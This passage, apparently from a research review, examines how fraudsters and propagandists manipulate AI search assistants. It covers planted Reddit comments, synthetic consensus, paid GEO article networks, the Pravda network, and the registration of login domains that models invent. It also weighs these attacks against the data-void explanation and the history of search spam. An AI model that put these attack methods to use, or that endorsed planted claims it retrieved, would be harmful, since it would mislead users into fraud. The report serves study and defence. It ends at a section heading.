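The published figure is 37.1%, and the difference is due to rounding. Altering three pages instead of one raised STORM's first factor to 87.5%, its second to 52.4% and the overall rate to 45.8%. More than half of the overall gain came from STORM being more likely to receive the text.

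Zhang and colleagues describe exposure as the bottleneck. That is accurate for Co-STORM's citations, because the agent cited the altered page every time it received it. Exposure only partly explains whether a report named the product, since all three agents left the product out of about half or more of the reports that could have included it. A report could also name a product without endorsing it, for example to question it.

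The added words are prominent in a short snippet, but they still affected answers when they appeared in a whole thread. The researchers placed about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads, three per topic, where they made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. When the agents received this text, Co-STORM named the product 52.5% of the time, STORM 40.6% and OmniThink 29.7%.

Triedman, one of the researchers, told 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be especially convincing when it closely resembles the query. This fits what Wan and colleagues found earlier. Zhang added that the models treat a random Reddit comment and an article from a government website almost the same.

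### Weaker results for crypto investments

The attack was less effective on questions about crypto investments. After receiving the altered text, Co-STORM named the fake investment in 30.0% of reports, OmniThink in 22.2% and STORM in none. The rates for a fake alternative to the roadside-assistance company AAA were 66.7%, 45.0% and 100%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an invented roadside service does not stand out in such a discussion, while models treat an unknown cryptocurrency with more caution.

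The crypto figures come from very few reports. The smallest whole numbers that fit the percentages are three of ten for Co-STORM, two of nine for OmniThink and none of seven for STORM. There were also fewer editable pages to target. Co-STORM retrieved only one user-generated page for more than one crypto question, while it retrieved 20 such pages for more than one question about canceling Comcast service.

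SearchGEO also found a low attack success rate for investment questions. Averaged over all models and attacks, the rate was 5.3% for finance questions, 6.9% for health, 19.4% for law and 22.0% for consumer technology. The finance questions covered topics such as funds and investment strategies, and the technology questions covered topics such as password managers, antivirus programs and encrypted storage. A fake wallet app has more in common with a fake password manager than with a fund that promises high returns, so the low rates for investments may be a poor guide to wallet fraud, which neither study tested.

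### Other harms from a single bad page

SearchGEO and WARP focus on recommendations. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harms with 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. The researchers tested 17 models from 2025 by adding one unreliable page to the end of the real search results. If the agent searched again, it got only real results.

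GPT-4.1 mini did worst, giving the unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases when it had to answer from the results of one search. The rate was 77.8% when it could decide whether to search and 57.4% in a multi-step research system. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with control over its own searches, gave the unsafe answer in 4.6% of cases. Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks, and prompt injection was generally among the least effective, much as in SearchGEO.

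These rates are probably higher than a random sample of bad pages would produce, because Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave the unsafe answer with the bad page and a safe one without it. This excluded pages that failed to mislead even a weak model.

More searching helped in this test. When required to search three times, GPT-4.1 mini failed in 49.9% of cases, and with nine searches it failed in 36.7%. Part of the benefit comes from the test's design, because every search after the first returned clean results. A fraudster who published several pages on the same topic could get them into the later searches too.

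The researchers also found poor sources in search results where they had planted nothing. Of 8,933 top-ranked results for realistic queries, 4.3% came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. Turning search on changed a model's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often toward accepting an unproven treatment.

### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Supporters of search filters can object that these tests assume or simulate the hardest part of the attack, which is getting planted text to the assistant. SearchGEO gives the attacker a place in the results. WARP lets the search engine decide whether the page comes up, but it assumes that the comment would stay online, enter the search index and appear in the snippet. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long such comments survive moderation. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has been detecting and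 removing manipulated content for 20 years.

After an early draft of the WARP paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements reported similar attempts. One moderator told 404 Media about a post that appeared to come from someone worried about their cholesterol. After others commented, the poster added a link to an app for tracking peptide doses, and the moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post. In response, Zhang and colleagues simulated their attack on 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM received the altered text for 99 questions and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. The rate was lower than in the main test largely because the altered text came up less often across the more varied questions.

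Paid placement is also an established business. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and used the accounts that published them to find others. They linked 1,985 accounts to 466,357 apparent promotions, mostly for ordinary products. In October 2026 they asked nine live assistants the kinds of questions the articles were written to answer. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20% if it counts every cited page that named one of the network's clients, but that figure includes genuine coverage.

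Network accounts had written 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's Wenxin, which draws heavily on Baidu's own publishing platform, and none of those cited by ChatGPT. The questions came from the network's own targets, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

It is harder to tell whether the articles changed the answers. Assistants named a client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning that client, and in 15% of other answers. But an already popular brand would be more likely both to appear in the sources and to be recommended. In a separate set of questions about 14 clients, the clients with more articles were not named more often. Tang and colleagues therefore present the link as an association.

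Experiments on live products provide stronger evidence that planted pages change answers. Guerra and colleagues published 56 pages, each making a different fabricated claim on a subject with little or no reliable coverage, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of 504 responses. Whether a page appeared depended mainly on where it was hosted. Pages on a website more than six years old appeared in 78% of Gemini's responses, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google never appeared.

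In 109 responses, about 22% of the total, the assistant used or cited the planted content with no warning nearby, which is this test's closest measure of endorsement. The questions contained the attacker's terms or claims, so the planted pages faced little competition. A fake wallet would have to compete with real ones on a question such as "Which crypto wallet is safest?"

The researchers did not test WARP on commercial research agents because they considered it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web. They did check which sources these agents cited for the same 176 questions. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (three of 748). An attacker posting Reddit comments would probably have far fewer chances to influence OpenAI's product.

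### Would newer models resist?

Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced, and WARP's agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which was already old and weak at the time. Newer models resist some attacks much better. *ANGLER* (2026) placed four kinds of attack, including pop-ups and distracting content, in the pages that browsing agents visited. These attacks succeeded in 29% to 42% of runs on GPT-4o, at most 0.5% on GPT-6.1 Sol and at most 2.3% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Direct prompt injection, which the benchmark counts separately, still succeeded in 32.5% of runs on GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.8% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

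ANGLER tests attempts to hijack an agent, so its low rates may not carry over to false reviews and forged studies. Progress against those has been uneven. Between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the overall attack success rate in SearchGEO fell from 31.4% to 25.8%, and synthetic consensus became much less effective, but the success rate of citation chains rose from 65.9% to 75.0%.

Many users also don't use a company's strongest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the attacker's claim in 33 of SearchGEO's 264 attacks, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.4 nano failed 17 times and GPT-5.4 mini twice. Chen and colleagues warn that price tiers can become safety tiers if a company uses a cheaper model without telling users that it is easier to fool.

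## The view that missing information explains most bad answers

An assistant can give a bad answer even when nobody tried to deceive it. It may repeat a rumor, an advertisement or a copied page because its search found nothing better. People who hold this third view expect publishing good information to help more than hunting for manipulators.

The idea comes from research on search engines. In a 2019 report, Golebiewski and boyd described data voids and listed five situations that produce them. Breaking news creates a void because people start searching before reporters have established the facts. A newly coined term has no pages about it except those that introduced it, and publishers stop writing about a term that has gone out of use. An unusually worded search can miss the good pages on a familiar subject. A loaded question, such as one that assumes a conspiracy, may find only pages by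 believers, because reliable publishers never addressed it in those words. Guerra and colleagues used the same five situations to design their 56 planted pages.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Much of the current argument goes back to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network aimed its articles at AI models, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

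For the audit, NewsGuard put 15 false claims to each of ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.6%) repeated the false claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. One claim was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. When asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

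Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argued that gaps in coverage were a better explanation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

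| Type of claim | Example | Answers | Cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked | NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's audit | Ukraine's president banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Obscure, found only in Pravda stories | The Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues infer that chatbots use Pravda when better sources have not covered a claim. They argue that an ordinary user would rarely see such an answer, because the user would have to ask a very specific question about a neglected topic and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail.

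The difference between 33.6% and 5% comes partly from how the studies were designed. A third of NewsGuard's prompts tried to produce misinformation, and its analysts counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the hostile prompts on the grounds that real users include propagandists and people looking for support for what they already believe. It also explains that later repeats of an audit give different results partly because chatbots begin to cite debunks once these are published, which is a good argument for the data-void view. In an informal retest published in November 2025 by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers, although the companies had probably updated their models by then too.

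Neither study establishes what caused the false answers. Only 56 answers in NewsGuard's audit linked to Pravda articles, and some of those refuted the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. Some of these came from chatbots that never cite sources, and others may have drawn on different websites or on the model's training.

The study by Alyukov and colleagues has a similar problem. Its percentages imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and Gemini never cited Pravda. The evidence about data voids therefore applies more to the Pravda citations, most of which came from Copilot, than to the false answers. The pattern in the table also fits both theories, because a successful manipulator would have the most influence on obscure questions, where there is the least competition.

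Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk. But a network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many data voids even if it doesn't target them.

### Invented login pages

Sometimes the information is missing only from the model's memory. For Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models in 2025 where to log in to 50 brands. They used everyday wording, such as explaining that they had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 domains, of which the right brand owned 64. Of the other 33, or 34% of the total, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

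Netcraft's figure counts each domain once, however often the models gave it, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand does not own. Suppose a model names a bank's real domain in nine answers out of ten and an invented one in the tenth. Half of the domains on the list would be wrong, but only 10% of users would get the invented one.

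Assistants did worse on smaller brands, such as credit unions and regional banks, than on global ones. Netcraft attributes this to how rarely the smaller brands appear in training data. These brands have websites, so an assistant that searched before answering could often avoid the mistake.

*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how a fraudster can choose which domains invented by AI models to register. The fraudster asks models many realistic questions about a brand and collects the domains they make up. The most useful are those that several models invent, or that one model invents repeatedly, because real users will probably receive them too. The fraudster then puts a copy of the brand's login page on the chosen domain. Blocklists and reputation scores offer little protection at first because a new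 domain has no history.

Unit 42 ran 685,339 prompts about 913 brands through two models and collected 2.1 million web addresses, of which 13,229 were confirmed as malicious. The models also invented about 250,000 domains that were still unregistered. The prompts deliberately exploited known weaknesses in the models, so these figures don't measure the risk to ordinary users. The team flagged some domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them. This shows that invented domains can predict fraud, though an attacker might think of the same plausible name without using a model.

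Netcraft also reports a case that missing information cannot explain. When someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link was a fake page hosted on Google's free website service, and the bank's real site appeared further down.

### A retailer that lost its website

The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and the clothing company Next bought it. The brand no longer had an official website, but people kept looking for one. That June, The Guardian reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. According to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026), the answer listed products and prices with links to sources, including copies of the retailer's site. The copies offered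 discounts of up to 80%.

*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, from the British consumer-protection body National Trading Standards, cites Ask Silver data showing that AI recommendations sent hundreds of visitors a day to scam sites that take payment for goods that never arrive. National Trading Standards blames criminals who plant documents in a model's training data. Anna Jones of Ask Silver also raised that possibility, but in comments quoted in TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), she said the scammers had taken advantage of the missing website.

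The available details suggest that the fake shops reached ChatGPT's answers through search. ChatGPT cited them as sources, and OpenAI responded by removing them from its search index. A fake shop that appears in a search for the brand's name can reach the answer without any change to the model's training.

The missing website is only part of the explanation. Ask Silver found that ChatGPT also linked to copies of the website of Dunelm, a home-furnishings retailer that still has its own site. Somebody also had to build the copies of Russell & Bromley's site, under names such as russellandbromleylondon, before ChatGPT could find them.

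### Newly launched tokens

A new crypto token usually starts in a data void. Its sellers write the first pages about it, including the website, the technical description and the social media posts. Independent coverage takes time, and most small tokens may never get any. If someone asks on launch day whether the token is safe, even an excellent search engine will return mostly the sellers' account.

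Honest tokens also start without coverage, so a lack of coverage is weak evidence of fraud. A polished website is weak evidence of honesty because fraudulent tokens have them too. Suppose 40% of new tokens are frauds (an invented figure) and every new token has a polished website. After reading the website, an assistant should still put the chance of fraud at 40%. It can report what the sellers claim, but it has no grounds for calling the token safe.

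The way people hear about tokens adds to the problem. Guerra and colleagues assume that the attacker first introduces a name to the victim, for example through a chat group, and that the victim then looks it up. Their example is an invented children's supplement called Ulvexa, but a token would work in the same way. When the researchers added phrases from the planted page to a neutral question, the share of ChatGPT's answers that contained the page or its content rose from 28.6% to 39.3%. Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro showed smaller increases. A buyer whose question repeats a promoter's slogans may be more likely to get the promoter's page back.

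A skeptical question had little effect on whether the planted page appeared, but it made warnings more common. When an assistant used or cited the page, it added a warning in 41% of answers to skeptical questions and 16% of answers to neutral ones.

### Gaps that fraudsters find or make

Anyone who invents a name also creates a data void. In *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*, Landymore recalls a BBC journalist who wrote a blog post about being a champion hot dog eater, and ChatGPT then repeated the claim to other users. The same method works for a fake product or service. For example, a fraudster promoted an invented programming interface for the Solana blockchain with tutorials and forum posts.

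A fraudster can also wait for a gap in the available information. Among the five kinds of void Guerra and colleagues tested, breaking news gave the attacker the best odds, at 3.57 times the average. The crypto equivalent might be the hours after an exchange is hacked, when customers search for a refund page the exchange has not yet published. Loaded questions gave the worst odds, at 0.29 times the average, possibly because such questions make models more cautious.

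Planted material can also spread to better-known sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites. An assistant could then find the same claim on a page with a much better reputation, so it would appear to have found the missing information.

Even when information is completely missing, an assistant can say that it found nothing reliable instead of giving a bad answer. Guerra and colleagues' planted pages were absent from 58% of responses, even on the sites that Google had indexed.

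### What one reliable page would show

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the search results for a single question. Researchers would ask the assistant the question with and without the planted page, and with and without one reliable page that addresses the same claim. The table gives invented error rates for a question about a fake wallet.

| Share of bad answers (invented) | No reliable page | One reliable page |
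|---|---|---|
| No planted page | 2% | 1% |
| Planted page | 40% | 10% |

From the 40% in the lower left, removing the planted page cuts the error rate by 38 points, or 95%, and adding the reliable page cuts it by 30 points, or 75%. Either explanation could therefore account for most of the bad answers. The two shares add up to more than 100% because many of the errors occur only when the planted page is present and the reliable page is missing. If adding the reliable page left the rate near 40%, missing information would be a poor explanation. If the rate stayed high without the planted page, the model would probably be fabricating information.

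The reliable page would have to discuss the fake wallet itself, because general advice on wallet safety would not supply the missing information. Researchers should also try adding an irrelevant page of the same length, in case any extra text weakens the planted claim's effect.

Guerra and colleagues leave the comparison with well-covered topics to future work. The closest existing evidence is mixed. Alyukov and colleagues found no Pravda citations in answers about widely debunked claims. In SearchGEO, however, the model often endorsed a product when given synthetic consensus, even though it also received seven ordinary results. Those results covered the general topic, such as diabetes supplements, but could not show that the product was fake, because the researchers had just made it up. Plenty of good information about a subject may therefore do little to counter a false claim about a new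 product.

No one has collected a representative sample of real bad answers and sorted them by cause, so the claim that missing information explains most of them is untested. Still, it suggests some simple precautions. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines detect data voids and pass a warning to the assistant, and that news organizations help fill them in advance. A company that buys a defunct brand can keep an official page at the old address. No independent source can publish information about every token on the day it launches, so the assistant would have to tell the user that all the pages it found came from the sellers.

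## Do manipulators adapt when filters improve?

SEO-Bench tested spam techniques that are older than AI assistants, so its 99.78% blocking rate is a poor guide to how well filters will block what spammers try next. People who trust search filters expect them to keep up, while people who worry about planted evidence expect manipulators to notice which pages have stopped working and write different ones. The history of ordinary search spam offers evidence on this question, because researchers followed some of the same trades through several filter changes.

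### Hacked websites that led to pharmacies

Around 2010, Google searches for prescription drugs often returned pages from universities and other respected organizations whose websites had been hacked. Criminals had added cloaking code to these sites. The code gave Google's crawler, the program that reads pages for the index, the site's normal text with drug names and links mixed in. It sent people who clicked through from a drug search to an unlicensed pharmacy and showed everyone else the usual site, so the site's owner had little reason to suspect a break-in.

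For *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011), Leontiadis, Moore and Christin ran 218 drug queries a day for nine months and saved the top 64 results for each. About a third of the results came from more than 7,000 hacked sites. Nine of the 23,042 domains that appeared in the first six months were on a list of verified legitimate pharmacies.

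The researchers treated an infection as over once the site stopped redirecting visitors or dropped out of the results. The median infection lasted 47 days, and 16% lasted all 192 days of the main sample. Infections lasted longest on sites with a high PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on incoming links. The median was 153 days for sites with a score of 7 or more and 17 days for sites with a score of zero. University sites made up 6% of the hacked sites but 35% of their total impact, a measure of how often and how high they appeared in the results. A filter that favors established websites would have helped these attacks.

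*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) extends the same team's measurements to September 2013. It found that the share of results that redirected visitors rose from about 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, even though Google and the browser makers introduced several changes during this period that should have reduced it.

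| Change | Why it should have helped | Redirecting results, as a share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011: Google demotes low-quality pages | Hacked pages should rank lower | Fell 2.3 points, then rose 15.5 points between April and June |
| October 2011 to March 2012: Google gradually stops telling websites what a visitor searched for | Hacked sites used the search words to decide whom to redirect | Rose 9.9 points |
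| July 2012 to January 2013: Firefox, Safari and Chrome switch to encrypted search | Websites no longer receive the search words from most desktop users | Leveled off, then fell by about 20 points |

To let honest websites prepare, Google had announced that it would remove the search words. The criminals had the same notice, and some of them began to use cookies to recognize visitors.

The fall in 2013 is the best evidence in this study that a defense worked, although Leontiadis and colleagues can't show that the browsers caused it. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common whenever redirects became rarer, so some operators probably switched methods. Others may have redirected users with malicious code that the researchers' software could not detect, but such code appeared in at most 7% of all results in 2013, too few to explain a fall of 20 percentage points.

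Website owners and search engines also became faster at removing infections. The median time fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in 2013, but the number of hacked sites per 100 search results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012. A simple formula shows why faster removal may achieve little:

$$\text{sites live at once} = \text{new sites per day} \times \text{days each site lasts}$$

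An operator who wants to keep 300 hacked sites in the results needs 10 new ones a day if each lasts 30 days, and 20 a day if each lasts 15. Halving the lifetime doubles the work, but this matters only if new sites are hard to get. The same applies to a fraudster who posts comments from disposable accounts.

The criminals had fewer replacements for other parts of the business. Many hacked sites sent visitors through a traffic broker, a server that passed them on to a pharmacy. Among sites seen for at least two days, the median broker survived for 86 days and the median hacked site for 34, which suggests that defenders had focused less on brokers. Only seven networks hosted more than ten brokers a day. After one American cloud provider apparently shut down the brokers on its network in 2013, some moved to a Dutch network. Leontiadis and colleagues therefore propose that hosting companies act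 together, but nobody had tried this when they wrote.

Manipulators may have little reason to change when nobody interferes with them. For *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) infiltrated a network of hacked websites that one operator used to promote scams such as fake antivirus software. The network was modest in size and kept mostly the same sites over time, which the researchers took as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

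### Counterfeit sellers with spare domains

A lower search rank matters to a fraudster only if it reduces sales. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) measured both rank and sales for sellers of counterfeit luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014, they checked the top 100 Google results every day for 100 search terms in each of 16 product categories, most of them single brands. They found 2.8 million manipulated results leading to 7,484 stores, and linked more than half of the results to 52 campaigns. A campaign's peak, the period containing at least 60% of its manipulated results, lasted 51 days on average.

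The researchers estimated sales by placing test orders and comparing the order numbers. If a store issues order number 1,200 one week and 1,270 the next, other customers started at most 69 orders in between. Some of those customers would have left before paying, so the method gives only an upper limit on sales, but it still shows whether business is rising or falling.

Orders generally rose and fell with the number of manipulated results. The clearest case was a campaign the researchers called KEY. Most of its pages disappeared from the top 100 in December 2013, and Google labeled about half of the rest as hacked. Orders at its stores slowed soon afterward, and the stores later stopped processing orders. Google's demotion of the pages probably hurt the campaign, though its operators may also have stopped promoting them.

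Search engines may need to demote spam pages well beyond the first page of results. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no pages in the top ten for most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high.

Warning labels had less effect because Google applied them to only 2.5% of the manipulated results. It usually labeled only a site's home page, although the fraud was often on the inner pages. Where the researchers could observe the delay, hacked sites went unlabeled for 13 to 32 days on average.

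Brand owners seized about 40,000 store domains through the courts in a little over two years, but the researchers saw seizures at only 290 of the 7,484 stores (3.9%). These stores had already been in the search results for about seven to ten weeks on average. After the seizures, the campaigns redirected visitors from 187 of the 290 stores (64%) to new ones. This took an average of seven days for domains seized by one law firm and 15 days for those seized by another company. One campaign replaced a seized store within 24 hours.

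Some counterfeit sellers may have changed domains before their old ones were seized. One counterfeit Chanel store moved to a new domain at the end of June 2014. When Chanel seized the old domain on July 11, the campaign promoting the store was already sending visitors to the new one. A new domain cost a few dollars, and the legal process to seize one cost 50 to 100 times as much.

Payments may have been an easier target. The researchers' purchases from 16 stores went through only three banks, so a bank that refused their business could have affected many stores at once. Wang and colleagues left testing this to future work. Scammers who take payment directly in crypto don't need a bank, which removes one of the more promising ways to stop the fraud.

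### A trade in links

In *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) studied private blog networks, groups of websites that look independent but exist to sell links to other website owners. Older link farms were often easy to recognize, but the spammers who run these networks try to make each site pass for an ordinary blog. They often buy domains that already have links from unrelated websites.

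The researchers revived 12 expired websites, left them unchanged for at least four months and then bought a different link service for each, at prices from $6 to $86. They tracked the sites for three months. The most expensive services raised one commercial reputation score for all four of their sites, but the gain lasted for only one. On Google, those four sites showed no clear improvement and two fell. On Bing, four of the 12 sites, including one that had used a $6 service, rose from outside the top 50 to first place.

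Twelve purchases are too few to show how often bought links work, but they show that two search engines can react very differently to the same manipulation. Evidence that Google's filters work may therefore not apply to an assistant that uses another search engine.

In 2013 Google penalized a large network called Anglo Rank, making all of its domains useless for promoting customers. The trade continued. Van Goethem and colleagues later scanned 52,777 sites and identified 3,552 as belonging to such networks.

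The long-term trend may still favor the filters. Redirects made up nearly 60% of the results for drug queries at their peak in 2012, while the spam that Chen and colleagues found for SEO-Bench made up about 0.3% of Google's results. But the drug queries were ones that criminals were known to target, and SEO-Bench used many ordinary trending terms, so the improvement is probably much smaller than the difference between these figures.

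### When a better filter could encourage attacks

In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) uses game theory to argue that making attacks less likely to succeed can lead to more of them. In his model, two rival businesses repeatedly decide whether to manipulate an assistant's rankings. Each would gain by attacking alone, but an attack can provoke the other to attack. If both succeed, users trust the assistant less and both businesses lose customers.

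A simplified game with invented numbers shows how this works. Two rivals share a market worth $100 a month, and each normally gets $50. An attack costs $5 and succeeds with probability $p$. A business that succeeds alone takes the whole $100. If both succeed, users leave and neither business sells anything. If one business attacks first, it gains

$$50p - 5$$

on average that month. The rival then attacks every month too. From then on, each business expects to earn $50(1-p^2) - 5$ dollars a month, so the first attacker loses

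$$50p^2 + 5$$

a month compared with peace. Suppose each month matters half as much to the business as the month before. All later months together then count as much as one month now, so the business attacks if the gain exceeds the monthly loss.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Gain this month | Later loss | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40.00 | $45.50 | No |
| 50% | $20.00 | $17.50 | Yes |
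| 10% | $0.00 | $5.50 | No |

In this example, a filter that cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 50% makes attacking worthwhile, because less damage results if both businesses attack. Cutting the rate to 10% prevents the attack.

This result depends on businesses expecting to stay in the market. Hu finds that restraint is easier to sustain when businesses care more about future profits. Someone who plans to drain a token's funds next week and disappear has little reason to fear a rival's retaliation. Only the immediate gain matters to them, and it falls whenever the success rate falls. The paradox is therefore more relevant to marketing than to crypto fraud.

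### A network that writes for assistants

Tang and colleagues' study of paid articles in China is the closest equivalent to these histories for AI assistants. They started with the accounts that published their two test articles and collected the names of other clients. They then searched three Chinese platforms for those names and added accounts whose posts looked coordinated. Signs of coordination included copied titles and several accounts promoting the same client within a day.

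This led to 3,755 accounts, and the researchers analyzed the articles from 1,985 of them. They knew of payment only for the two articles they had ordered, so their total of 466,357 paid articles is an inference. Only 11% of the titles contain the name of a client they had identified. The researchers classified the rest using title patterns, the text of the titles and each account's history. A human checker agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153.

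On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account in the network has nine followers, compared with 913 for the 11 genuine news outlets in the study. On Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, the network's median account has thousands. An account with few followers can still be useful to a client if search engines and assistants find its articles.

The network expanded mainly by adding accounts, much as the pharmacy criminals hacked more websites. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of active accounts in the main Bilibili group rose from 349 to 850, while the average number of paid articles per account rose only from 54 to 62. The actual growth may have been smaller, because the researchers could see only accounts that still existed in 2026. Many accounts publish paid articles only briefly. Of those that joined in 2025, 56% published none in the last 60 days of the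 study.

The articles also changed as Chinese assistants began to search the web. Recommendation lists and similar buying guides rose from 16% of the group's paid articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Most of the increase came from new accounts, while older accounts changed little. A typical title is a question about which brand of liver-support tablets is best, close to what a customer might ask an assistant.

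About 96% of the articles for smaller brands promote ordinary goods and services. In earlier studies of Chinese search spam, at most about a fifth did, and much of the rest advertised gambling, pornography or other illicit trade. Financial services account for 14% of the articles, and at least one client is in crypto. Platforms may tolerate advertisements for skin cream longer than those for fake wallets, so a fraudster's articles may not last as long as this network has.

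### How much of it reaches the answers

The shares of cited pages that Tang and colleagues report range from 4.5% to 20% across three levels of attribution, each of which includes the pages from the level before.

| Level | What counts | All nine assistants | Baidu's Wenxin | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account wrote the page | 4.5% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Extended | Also pages that share a title or byline with the network | 7.2% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
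| Broad | Also any page that names the client in question | 20% | 38% | 18% | 16% |

The strict figure is probably too low because it misses copies of the network's articles on other websites. The choice of figure matters a lot for ChatGPT, because about one in six of its cited pages named a client but the researchers could not trace any of those pages to the network. The ChatGPT results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are old models.

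In a separate test, the researchers chose 14 of the network's clients that had long campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's product category, repeating each question three times. The assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%. The gap may be due to chance, because there were only 14 questions and answers to the same question tend to agree.

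The researchers did not compare the clients with similar smaller brands that had bought no articles, so the 52% rate doesn't show that the articles worked. The results also varied by category. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food.

All 14 clients had published many articles, so the first few could have helped even though article counts showed no link to being named. But the researchers also found no link among 40 other clients with a wider range of article counts. These results do not support vendors who promise that more articles will bring more recommendations.

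Some answers repeat the network's claims. One client, a bicycle brand, appears in 1,185 articles from 188 accounts. Many of the articles describe a "one king and four queens" hierarchy of bicycle makers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

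Reliable information seems to limit the articles' influence. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was trustworthy, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalized it, even though the network had published articles defending the company. A newly launched token has no such record for an assistant to find. The result supports the view that missing information is a large part of the problem.

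### After the broadcast

Chinese law already required advertisements to be recognizable as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide applied the rule to unlabeled online promotion. Pressure on generative engine optimization (GEO) increased after the televised investigation of March 15, 2026, which featured ranked lists. On April 30, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. On September 2, the agency classified malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning.

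The network kept publishing after the broadcast, and the number of Bilibili accounts posting paid articles each month did not fall, but the format of the articles changed. The share of paid articles with ranking titles, such as a top ten of skin creams, fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%, and other formats, such as reviews of a single brand, also became more common.

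Turnover among accounts probably explains part of this. Among 135 accounts that published at least 20 paid articles both before and after the broadcast, the share of ranking titles fell less, from 54% to 40%. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding detection or whether its clients had started ordering different articles.

The bicycle campaign changed later and much more suddenly. Rankings made up 87 of its 118 articles from March to August. In September, 71 of 80 articles took other forms, mainly news items, buying guides and supposed corrections. The corrections warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then presented the client's "real" position. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new formats, 16 had posted rankings for the same brand in August.

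The campaign began switching away from ranked lists within days of the regulator's September bulletin, but the researchers have no evidence that the bulletin caused the change. A filter that looked for ranked lists would have caught about three quarters of the campaign's articles between March and August, but only about one in nine in September.

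## How often assistants point people to fraudulent sites

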